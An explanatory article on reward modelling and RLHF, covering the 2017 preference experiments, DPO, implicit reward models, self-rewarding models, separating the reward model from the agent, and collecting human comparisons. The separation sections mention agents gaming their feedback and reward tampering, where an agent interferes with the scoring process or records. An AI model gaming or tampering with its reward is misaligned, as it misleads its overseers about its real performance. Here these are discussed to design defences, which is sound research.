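# Reward modelling: training an AI system on learned human preferences, and keeping the human feedback behind it sound

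## What a reward model is and where it sits in training

Reward modelling is a way of training an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People look at samples of the system's behaviour and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences as a score, and training then adjusts the system to raise its score. Chatbots such as ChatGPT were trained with a version of this method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

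The system being trained is called the agent. It may be a simulated robot or a language model, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next movement or word. One complete output or run of behaviour is called a rollout. In reinforcement learning, the agent produces rollouts, each rollout earns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead trains the model to imitate existing example outputs. Reinforcement learning needs a reward rather than examples, and for many tasks it is hard to say where the reward should come from.

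### Why preferences stand in for a formula

In Pong the reward is easy to program, because the game keeps score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks where it is not. A programmer would have to define a clean table in terms of the robot's sensor readings. A simple definition, such as "no objects in view of the camera", would give full reward to a robot that swept the plates onto the floor. Many goals in language are also hard to define. *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, gives the examples of judging which of two poems is better, which explanation is clearer, and which tone is kinder. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, holds that no single function could capture human preferences completely, and treats preference data as a proxy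 for them.

A person can instead show the agent what to do, which works when the person can do the task. Nobody can demonstrate how a one-legged robot should move its joints to do a backflip, but almost anybody can recognise one. Lambert makes the same point about text, where telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

People could report their judgements by scoring each output, say from 1 to 10, or by making a comparison, a judgement that one of two or more outputs is better. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for the simulated robots. They observed this while running the project but did not measure it separately. They did measure whether a reward model learns better from comparisons than from scores when both are free of human error. On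 the robot tasks it learned much better from comparisons, probably because the true rewards varied so much in size that exact totals were hard to predict. On the Atari games neither kind of label was consistently better. The case for comparisons therefore rests more on what people find easy than on any general advantage for the reward model.

### The training loop

The agent first produces a batch of rollouts. Software picks some of them, or short pieces of them, and shows them in pairs to people, who mark the better one in each pair. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, until it tends to give the higher score to the output that people chose. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent on new rollouts, and the reward model scores every one of them with no person involved. As the agent's behaviour changes, people compare pairs from its new rollouts, and the cycle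 repeats.

A reward model makes it possible to train an agent with limited human feedback. The agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to watch all of it would cost far too much. A few thousand judgements are affordable, and they can be enough if the reward model generalises from them to the millions of moments that nobody watches. But the agent then trains on predictions of what people would prefer, including any that are wrong.

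### The first full example: robots and Atari games

Others had trained agents from human ratings and rankings before 2017, mostly on small problems. That year, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the idea up to deep neural networks and tested it on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each task and game has a known reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure the results. In the games, they also blacked out the score on the screen.

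Contractors watched two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one "in which better things happen". They could also call a tie or click "can't tell". They were given a sentence or two of guidance for each task. For the four-legged Ant robot, they were to consider first whether it stood upright and then whether it moved to the right. For the submarine game Seaquest, they were to favour shooting fish and picking up divers, and mark down running out of air. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average.

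Three processes ran at once. One trained the agent on predicted rewards, another sent pairs of clips to the raters, and a third updated the reward model. The reward model gave a value to each moment of behaviour, and the difference between two clips' totals predicted which clip a person would pick, much as a gap in chess ratings predicts who will win. The model consisted of three networks whose outputs the researchers averaged. To choose which clips to show, the software generated ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those for which the three networks' predictions differed most. On some tasks, though, picking pairs at random worked better.

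The raters made 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. They saw less than 1% of what the agents did. Each game comparison showed two clips of 25 time steps, so they saw 275,000 of the 50 million steps the agents played in a game, or a little over half a percent. Watching all of that play at normal speed would have taken more than 900 hours, while the judging took about five hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one game cost about $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 in computing.

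With 700 comparisons, the robots came close to the performance of agents trained on the true reward. In another version, a program with access to the true reward answered the queries. Human raters ranged from half as efficient as this program to equally efficient, except on the Ant task. There the human labels did clearly better, apparently because the instruction to prefer an upright robot gave the agent useful guidance early on. With 1,400 of the program's labels, the agents did slightly better on average than agents trained directly on the true reward.

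The games were harder. With labels from the program, agents matched or came near ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong but did worse on Space Invaders and Breakout. Human labels worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback beat the one trained on the true reward, because random exploration seldom produces an overtaking move and raters rewarded any progress towards one.

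The team then trained behaviours for which no reward function existed. They used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach the one-legged Hopper robot to do consecutive backflips and land upright. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro car learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300.

These results show that the method can work with very little human time, but they are weaker evidence of how reliably it works. Each curve for human feedback comes from a single run, while the curves for the program's labels average three or five runs. The researchers also gave the feedback themselves for two of the robot tasks and for all the new behaviours. Some agents learned bizarre behaviour when all the comparisons came from the start of training, which was an early warning about the method.

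### From games to language models

OpenAI researchers applied the method to text in 2019, when they trained the language model GPT-2 to continue passages in a chosen style and to summarise articles, and in 2020 they trained larger models to summarise Reddit posts. In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's early assistant extended it to open-ended requests. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) dates reward models in language-model training to around 2022, which fits general assistants better than the first experiments. By then the procedure had settled into the three steps that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect preference data and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The first step is usually supervised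 fine-tuning, and the last usually includes a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the language model's outputs drift from those of the model it started from. People now compared complete answers instead of a second or two of movement, and the reward model usually gave each answer one score.

### What provides the reward in 2026

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) divides current practice into human feedback, rewards that a program can verify, and rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Anything that scores outputs during training is called a grader, and one training run may use several. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two of its open models, either a checking program or a reward model scores each sample within a single stage of reinforcement learning, depending on the task.

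Reward models trained on human comparisons are still used, though many no longer work as they did in 2017. Liu and colleagues distinguish discriminative reward models, which turn an answer directly into a number, from generative ones, which write a critique first and derive the score from it. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) is generative. It receives a conversation and two responses, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each, and gives two helpfulness scores and a ranking. Human judgement enters through the training data, which includes HelpSteer3, a set that *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes as 40,000 pairs of responses, each with a preference score from –3 to 3. For the earlier Nemotron-Cascade, NVIDIA's researchers also made pairs whose labels did not record anyone's opinion. They had a stronger model write the bad response and a weaker one write the good response,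 so the label came from how they built the pair.

When a language model grades by rubric, the standards for judging a response are written down before grading starts. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for a given prompt. A grader scores the response on each criterion, and in the simplest case the reward is the weighted sum of these scores. Some criteria describe faults and carry negative weight.

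*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) shows how much the choice of reward formula can matter. Mehta and Chen work at Surge AI, a company that sells training data, and trained NVIDIA's model on five of the company's datasets. In two of these, the reward is (c + 0.5a)/1.5, where c is the share of criteria that the response meets and a is 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise. On a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria, a response that meets nine gets 0.6 and one that meets all ten gets 1. Meeting the last unmet criterion therefore adds six times as much reward as meeting any other, which reflects a decision to value complete answers most. Experts wrote the rubrics, and a commercial language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, applied them.

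Human involvement can shrink further. Shan and Shao describe systems in which a language model writes the rubric for each prompt or revises it as the agent improves. They warn that the criteria can drift when rubric and agent change together. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on a family of open Chinese models, reports dropping conventional reward models. The agent itself grades tasks that are hard to verify, with the help of rubric-guided data and what the developers call "a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

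Even programs that check answers reflect human opinions. One set of NVIDIA's tasks consists of 2,847 problems from programming olympiads. Software compiles the agent's solution, runs it on each problem's tests and returns 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. Someone chose the problems and wrote the tests, and a test covers only what its writer thought of. Someone also decides what counts besides correctness. When NVIDIA trained a model to answer questions about videos, it wrote a preference for brevity into the reward. A correct answer kept its full reward if the reasoning before it ran to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) or fewer, and lost up to 5% if it ran longer. The method also needs a known answer to check against, and a request for a kinder tone doesn't have one.

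Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning describes a common compromise in which people judge hard or sensitive cases and AI provides most of the feedback.

### The feedback channel

Between a person's judgement and the number that trains the agent lies a chain of software and data, the feedback channel. For a reward model trained on comparisons it has six stages:

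1. Software selects outputs, and an interface displays them to a person.
2. The person judges them, usually under written instructions.
3. A database stores the judgement. In the 2017 experiments each record held two clips and the rater's choice, with ties split evenly; pairs marked "can't tell" never went in.
4. The reward model trains on the stored records.
5. The trained reward model scores new rollouts.
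6. Further code rescales the scores, combines them with any other rewards or penalties, and passes the result to the algorithm that updates the agent.

An error at any stage can leave later stages running normally. If the database records the wrong clip as the winner, the record still has a valid format, the reward model still trains on it, and the agent still improves according to the reward model's scores.

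With rubrics and checking programs, the first three stages are reduced to writing a file before training, and a mistake in that file affects every rollout it grades. Mehta and Chen found such mistakes in GDP.pdf, Surge AI's set of questions about documents, which they used for evaluation. AI systems audited the published criteria and judged 49 of them broken. The audit also led to clearer grading instructions for another 27. Correcting the rubrics raised the trained model's score from 24.2% to 31.0% without any change to the model.

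## Deciding how far to separate the reward model from the agent

Surge AI could correct its rubrics without retraining the model because the grader and the model were separate. Some training methods give up this separation by training the agent directly on human comparisons or having it grade its own answers, and they are often simpler to run. How much separation is worthwhile depends on its practical benefits, and some of the usual claims for it hold up better than others.

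### The case for learning the goal apart from the behaviour

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) make the fullest argument for separation in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research plan from DeepMind. They split training so that the reward model learns what to achieve and the agent learns how to achieve it. With this split, they expected that people would not have to judge every action or know which steps had led to a good outcome, and that developers could test the reward model by itself and switch to a stronger agent.

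The 2017 experiments showed that reward modelling saves human effort. But the saving comes from generalising from a few judgements, and an agent trained directly on those judgements generalises too. A reward model adds scores for behaviour that nobody has compared, including whatever the agent does later in training.

Testing the reward model by itself also catches some failures, but not all. Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned reward with the game's own score in nine Atari games, in plots that Leike and colleagues reproduce. The two agreed well in Beamrider, Hero and Q\*bert and poorly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. A developer who saw those plots would know which reward models to distrust. Ibarz and colleagues also froze the finished reward model from their best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model kept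 rising while its true game score collapsed. A reward model can therefore be accurate on the behaviour it has seen and still fail on what a new agent discovers.

That result also weakens the claim about plugging in a stronger agent, since the reward model failed with an agent that was merely new. Replacing the agent probably requires fresh human feedback. A bigger agent does not need a bigger reward model, at least for summarising Reddit posts. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), reward models picked the best of several summaries that an agent had written. A reward model much smaller than the agent picked about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

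The last benefit is that raters do not have to solve credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a result. Someone who cannot say which move won a game of Go can still say who won, and reinforcement learning leaves the agent to work out which moves mattered. In practice raters often do some of this work anyway, as the 2017 raters did in Enduro when they rewarded progress towards overtaking. Leike and colleagues allow for such hints. People who compare complete answers from a language model avoid the problem whether or not a separate reward model learns from their choices.

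### Is judging easier than doing?

These benefits depend on the assumption that for many tasks, as for the robot's backflip, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues support it with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once (a Hamiltonian cycle) can take exponential time with known algorithms, but checking a proposed trip is quick.

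They make an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer is no easier than giving one, because anyone who can tell that "yes" is right could have said "yes". They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write.

This exception also applies to reward models. A generative reward model that compares two answers writes a critique and then picks A or B, so a guess is right half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, checked whether correct picks came with sound critiques, using human critiques from HelpSteer3 as the standard. They report that usually 20 to 30% of correct picks came with flawed critiques. The share was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised reward model. The mismatch almost never occurred in mathematics, because flawed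 reasoning seldom produces the right number.

Judging the critiques was also hard. On 49 hand-labelled examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about a critique's soundness 73% of the time when asked directly, and GPT-4o mini only 27%. Comparing the main points with a human critique raised these figures to 92% and 73%. The sample is small and newer models may do better, but the results suggest that whether judging is easier depends on what the judge is given. They also suggest that a correct verdict is weak evidence of good judgement when only two verdicts are possible.

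People can't judge the outcomes of some tasks unaided. Leike and colleagues give machine code and folded proteins as examples, and propose recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help people evaluate harder ones.

### Training with no reward model

Imitation is the oldest alternative. It needs no reward, and Leike and colleagues thought it could produce useful research assistants, but even a perfect imitator can only do as well as its source. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from someone's behaviour to the reward they seem to be pursuing, but many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because every behaviour then scores the same.

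When a program can check the answer, a learned reward model may only make things worse. The developers of the Mellum 2 language model used only program checks for reinforcement learning, and every prompt in their training set had an unambiguous check. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) raises the concern that noise from a separate reward model "could dominate the gradient signal", the information the algorithm uses to adjust the agent.

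The closest alternative to reward modelling keeps the human comparisons but drops the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, known as DPO, which rearranges the RLHF objective so that the agent can be trained directly on the comparisons.

Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the agent gives answer y, π₀(y) the probability under the model it started from, and r(y) the reward. RLHF looks for the agent that maximises

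average of r(y) − β × average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

with both averages taken over the agent's own answers. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. Now define another agent, π\*, by

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This agent takes the starting model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. Substituting it into the objective gives

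β log Z − β × average of log(π(y)/π\*(y)).

The agent doesn't affect the first term. The average in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical. So π\* is the best possible agent for this reward.

In principle that solves the problem, but computing Z would mean adding up every possible answer. DPO avoids this by solving for the reward instead:

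r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

The usual model of human choice, named after Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Only the difference between the rewards matters. Both answers belong to the same prompt and share the same Z, so Z cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π\*(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π\*(B)/π₀(B))).

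Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute. DPO replaces π\* with the agent being trained and adjusts the agent to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The quantity β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is called the implicit reward.

Suppose β is 0.1, and the agent has become twice as likely as the starting model to give A and half as likely to give B. The implicit rewards are then about 0.07 for A and −0.07 for B, which gives a predicted 53% chance that people prefer A. If people did choose A, training widens the gap between the two rewards. It gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

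DPO needs no separate reward model and no new answers from the agent during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat RLHF at summarising and single-turn dialogue. It also does not restrict what the agent can learn, because under mild assumptions an implicit reward can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt that changes neither the predicted choices nor the best agent. However, the derivation assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices, and it does not show which agent training will reach from a limited number of comparisons.

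### How well the implicit reward generalises

The implicit reward can be tested like any other reward model, by checking how often it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit reward models on the same comparisons, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new data from the same source, the two were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and 7% at most.

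The difference also appeared in training. Lin and colleagues used each reward to label new answers from a 2-billion-parameter agent and trained the agent on those labels for two rounds. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with GPT-4's, one round of ordinary DPO had already raised the agent's win rate from 5.9% to 10.1%. Training with the explicit reward model then raised it to 13.9%, while training with the implicit reward raised it only to 11.1%.

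*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) complicates this by distinguishing changes of wording from changes of subject. The researchers trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, a public set of chat comparisons that GPT-4 labelled, and averaged the results over six language models. They also trained both kinds on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics comparisons.

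| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat answers | 75% | 65% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat answers | 67% | 60% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |
| Mathematics | New mathematics answers | 97% | 97% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics answers from another set | 99% | 52% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

The implicit reward did badly when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, it did as well as the explicit reward model or better, in one case by ten points. Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to how each kind computes its score. An explicit reward model puts a single layer on top of the language model's internal representation of the whole answer, so answers with similar meanings tend to get similar scores. The implicit reward adds up the probabilities of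 particular words, so raising the score of one phrasing can leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. In a small controlled test, they trained both kinds to prefer a few sentences expressing agreement to a few expressing disagreement. Both were perfect on the original sentences, but on paraphrases the explicit models stayed perfect while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time.

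An agent's phrasing changes throughout training even if the topics stay the same, so sensitivity to wording is a weakness in a reward that has to score new outputs. It matters less to a developer who makes one pass over a fixed set of comparisons and never uses the implicit reward to label anything.

But even then, training a separate reward model first seems to help, which is surprising because a reward model can contain no more information about human preferences than the comparisons it was trained on. Swamy and colleagues prove that training with or without a separate reward model leads to the same agent if the reward model and the agent can represent the same reward functions and optimisation is exact. They then tested both methods on the summarisation task, with the same data, starting model and optimiser. They trained one agent with DPO on the human comparisons. For the other, they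 trained a reward model on those comparisons, used it to rank 25 of the agent's own summaries for each post, and trained the agent on the best and worst as a new pair. The second agent won more often, with GPT-4o as judge. The same step also improved an agent that had already finished DPO, with no new human data.

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, so the quantity of samples was not the reason. The advantage also survived when all the comparisons came from one model's outputs, which counts against the explanation that reward models make better use of varied data. The explanation that fared best is that judging an output is simpler than producing one. A simple rule for recognising good summaries can be learned from few comparisons, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among agents that do well by a simple rule.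 They present this as the hypothesis they failed to refute, and most of the evidence comes from one task.

Razin and colleagues accept that this could explain why the resulting agents differ, but not why implicit rewards are less accurate. They trained a language model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles through its implicit reward. The model distinguished valid cycles from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, slightly better than an explicit reward model, but could not produce a single valid cycle. A model can evidently learn to recognise correct answers without learning to produce them, even when it uses the same weights for both.

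### Agents that grade themselves

A single model that can both perform tasks and judge the results could grade its own work. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University built such a system in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They argued that a frozen reward model stays only as good as the human data used to train it, while a model that also practises judging might improve at both judging and performing tasks.

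"Self-Rewarding Language Models" fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each one three times on a five-point rubric. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a preference pair for DPO, and the improved model repeated the process. Over three iterations, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Its grading also came to agree more closely with human rankings.

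There was no such gain in mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helped the model use its existing knowledge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge each step of its reasoning instead of the whole answer. In the version analysed by *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the model already gives it. Such a reward can make a model more consistent, but it also rewards wrong answers that the model is confident in.

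An agent that grades its own outputs may favour them, a bias that a separate judge is meant to catch. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that language models used as judges can favour models similar to themselves, and self-grading is the extreme case. Another survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), reports that if the agent improves and its judging does not, the feedback stops being informative and the agent starts gaming it. Meta-rewarding, in which the same model also grades its own gradings and trains on the results, may help its judging keep improving, but it doesn't add an independent check.

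### Updating the reward model alongside the agent

Several methods from 2026 keep a separate reward model but let it change during training. They all do this because the agent's outputs drift away from the data the reward model was trained on, and because new human labels, or full retraining at every step, would cost too much.

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the reward model access to the agent's hidden states, the numbers the agent computes internally as it processes a text. They had found that answers on the same side of a preference have more similar hidden states than answers on opposite sides, especially in the deeper layers. Their method, R2M, combines the reward model's own representation of an answer with a summary of the agent's hidden states, and gives the hidden states more weight as training goes on. After each update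 of the agent, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt and trains only a small part of the reward model on these pairs, which limits the computation needed.

With Llama 3 8B as the agent, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 30.2% to 38.2%. The reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, and to 77.4% with a smaller agent. Control experiments suggest that the hidden states account for most of the benefit. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 26.4%, below ordinary training. When they left out the hidden states but still updated the reward model on its own rankings, the win rate reached only 31.8%. On a summarisation task, that reduced version lowered the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%, while full R2M raised it to 81.6%. A reward model that learns from its own rankings without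 the hidden states can therefore get worse.

SAVE, a method from *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also takes its labels from the reward model. An added component predicts the average reward for each prompt. Answers that score clearly above this average are labelled good, those clearly below it are labelled bad, and the reward model is trained to widen the difference between the two groups' scores. The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. An agent trained with it had a length-adjusted win rate of 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2, up from 51.7%.

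These gains are real, though SAVE's are small, but neither method adds any human judgement. If the reward model overrates long answers, long answers will be labelled as good and the next update will strengthen the error. With R2M, the score also depends on the agent's internal state as well as its text, so the same answer can receive a different score later in training for reasons that a person reading it could not see.

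The work on human critiques by Wang, Wang and colleagues shows a middle way. The model under training is itself a generative reward model, and a second model, the MetaRM, learns to score its critiques. The MetaRM updates throughout training, but its targets come from the subset of examples for which people wrote critiques. It then scores the model's critiques on the remaining examples. This version did about as well as one with human critiques for every example, and the human critiques provide a correction from outside the training loop.

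### Separation comes in degrees

A reward model described as separate often has its own weights but shares most other things with the agent. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers often build both from the same fine-tuned model, adding one layer to the reward model to produce the score, and Swamy and colleagues add that the two often share a training set. Developers can choose whether to separate the weights, the training data, the running processes, the access rights and the teams in charge, and each kind of separation addresses a different fault.

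| What is separate | What it buys | What it costs | Fault it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developers can test, freeze or replace the reward model without changing the agent | A second model to train and run | Two models with the same ancestor can share its biases |
| Training data | A mistake in the agent's examples does not automatically reach the reward model | More data to collect and check | The same raters or instructions can put the same mistake in both sets |
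| Running process | A bug in the agent's program is less likely to disturb the scoring | Extra machines, network traffic and delay | The agent's process may still have permission to alter scores or records |
| Access rights | The agent cannot change the stored judgements, the scoring code or the reward | Permissions to maintain, and slower debugging | The agent can still earn reward with outputs that the reward model overrates |
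| Responsible team | Someone other than the agent's developers decides whether the reward model is good enough | Staff, handovers and slower changes | Both teams may trust the same flawed test |

DPO has none of the first three kinds of separation, and a self-rewarding model separates its two roles only by prompt. R2M keeps separate weights but connects the two models at every step. To run them on different machines, Huang and colleagues suggest placing a copy of the part of the reward model that reads the hidden states next to the agent. For a 512-token text, this cuts the data sent during each scoring step by a factor of 256, but it also puts part of the reward model on the agent's machine.

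Access rights matter more as agents gain the ability to run code. Leike and colleagues observe that a more accurate reward model would not stop reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, and that the defence may have to lie in the software and hardware. The closest their plan comes to separate teams is a secret test suite held by a third party. A small team working on a summariser can reasonably skip most of this separation. It becomes more worthwhile the more the agent can access and the further training will take it from the behaviour people have judged.

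### When the reward model is right and the agent is not

Even complete separation protects only the definition of the goal. An agent can train on a correct reward model and still learn to pursue something else. Leike and colleagues call this the reward-result gap. They define it as the difference between the reward model and the reward function the agent appears to be optimising, which is the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's behaviour.

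Suppose a reward model correctly scores a cleaning robot by how clean the table is, and every table in training stands by a window. A robot that learned to wipe whatever stands by the window would earn full reward. In a house with the table in the middle of the room, it would wipe the wrong furniture. This could happen even though the reward model is correct, because nothing in training distinguished the two goals.

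The gap also has more ordinary causes. Rewards may be too rare or of the wrong size for the algorithm to learn from, training may stall, or the agent may never try the behaviour that would score best. Even agents that are optimal in theory can fail to find the best policy if they explore too little.

A separate reward model helps developers find out why an agent misbehaved. They can run the bad rollout through the reward model. A high score suggests that the reward model is at fault, while a low score suggests a problem with the agent's training. DPO doesn't allow this check, because every agent is by construction the best possible agent for its own implicit reward. Developers need outside evidence to tell whether that reward is the one people wanted.

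Measuring the gap directly is harder because it would require inferring the agent's goal from its behaviour, and many goals fit the same behaviour. The wiping robot looks perfect until someone moves the table, so the agent needs its own tests in situations that training did not cover. Leike and colleagues also suggest adapting the reward model to a particular agent's weaknesses, for instance by steering the agent away from unsafe situations. A reward model adapted this way no longer describes only what people want, and it may suit the next agent less well.

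## Collecting human comparisons

A reward model that predicts raters' choices perfectly will still mislead the agent if the raters chose for the wrong reasons. This happened to OpenAI in 2019, in the same project where a bug flipped the sign of the reward.

### A summariser that learned to copy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Raters from the labelling company Scale AI read each text with four summaries and picked the best. Their instructions asked for a useful summary that stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. The instructions also told raters to penalise anything that was not in the text, but did not mention copying.

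After the model was trained on 60,000 of these choices, raters preferred its summary to a human-written one for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the share of summary sentences that do not appear in the source and reports how many of 30 summaries the researchers judged accurate.

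| Source of the summaries | New sentences, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.7% | 98.9% | not given | not given |
| GPT-2 before training on the task | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Human comparisons | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then human comparisons | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

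The model copied selectively. It reused the first three words of 78% of news articles, but did so for only 1.4% of articles that began with a preamble such as "Winner:".

Part of the explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 sometimes copied before any training, and raters rewarded the copied summaries, which were true. But raters also preferred the first three sentences of a text to the human-written summary for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. Accuracy can't explain this, because the researchers read the human summaries and found them accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They concluded that raters wanted to work quickly and had found a shortcut, which OpenAI describes as "if the summary copies, then select it".

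That is an inference from the raters' choices, but the agreement figures in the paper's appendix fit it. Raters who share a shortcut should agree with each other more than with people who don't use it. On Reddit posts, two raters picked the same summary 46% of the time, while a rater and a researcher did so 38% of the time. Two researchers agreed 61% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. The 38% has a margin of five points either way, so the pattern is only suggestive. Scale AI also had to return labels within about half an hour, which made it hard to catch poor work before the reward model trained on it.

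Ziegler and colleagues advised making the task less ambiguous, and suggested asking raters to describe or correct what is wrong with a summary. Raters who compare two flawed summaries have to decide which kind of flaw is worse, and honest people disagree about that. Two raters who describe or correct flaws may also disagree about which is worst, but they can still accept that each has found a real one, which makes their work easier to check.

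The follow-up project still collected comparisons but changed almost all of the process around them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, first compared summaries themselves, argued over their disagreements and only then wrote instructions. New raters did a paid training round that showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before each comparison, raters read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they thought each one meant, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. On one set of pairs, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

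### Which prompts and outputs to show

Prompts should resemble what users will ask. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took prompts from two public collections of real chatbot conversations and sampled them to cover a range of topics, languages and difficulty. Raters can also write the prompts themselves. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers talked to Anthropic's models about anything they liked, chose between two replies at every turn and continued from the one they chose. This produces natural conversations, but a person who has just voiced an opinion may favour the reply that flatters it. Lambert lists as an open question whether someone else should judge the replies.

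The HelpSteer3 team paired answers from 17 models, which suits a dataset that many developers will use. According to Lambert, a developer training one agent does better with that agent's own recent outputs, because each model has its own tendencies and the reward model has to tell that agent's good outputs from its bad ones. Two outputs from the same agent are harder to compare. In the 2020 summarisation project, raters' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65%, when the least proficient raters compared two samples from the same agent, to about 85%, when the best raters compared a model's summary with a human one.

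It also matters whether raters are asked to pick the better reply or the worse one. When Bai and colleagues collected data on harmful requests, they asked raters to pick the more harmful reply so that the raters could keep provoking the model. The conversations therefore got steadily worse and contained few examples of the model handling a harmful request well. The researchers believed this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have raters choose the better reply.

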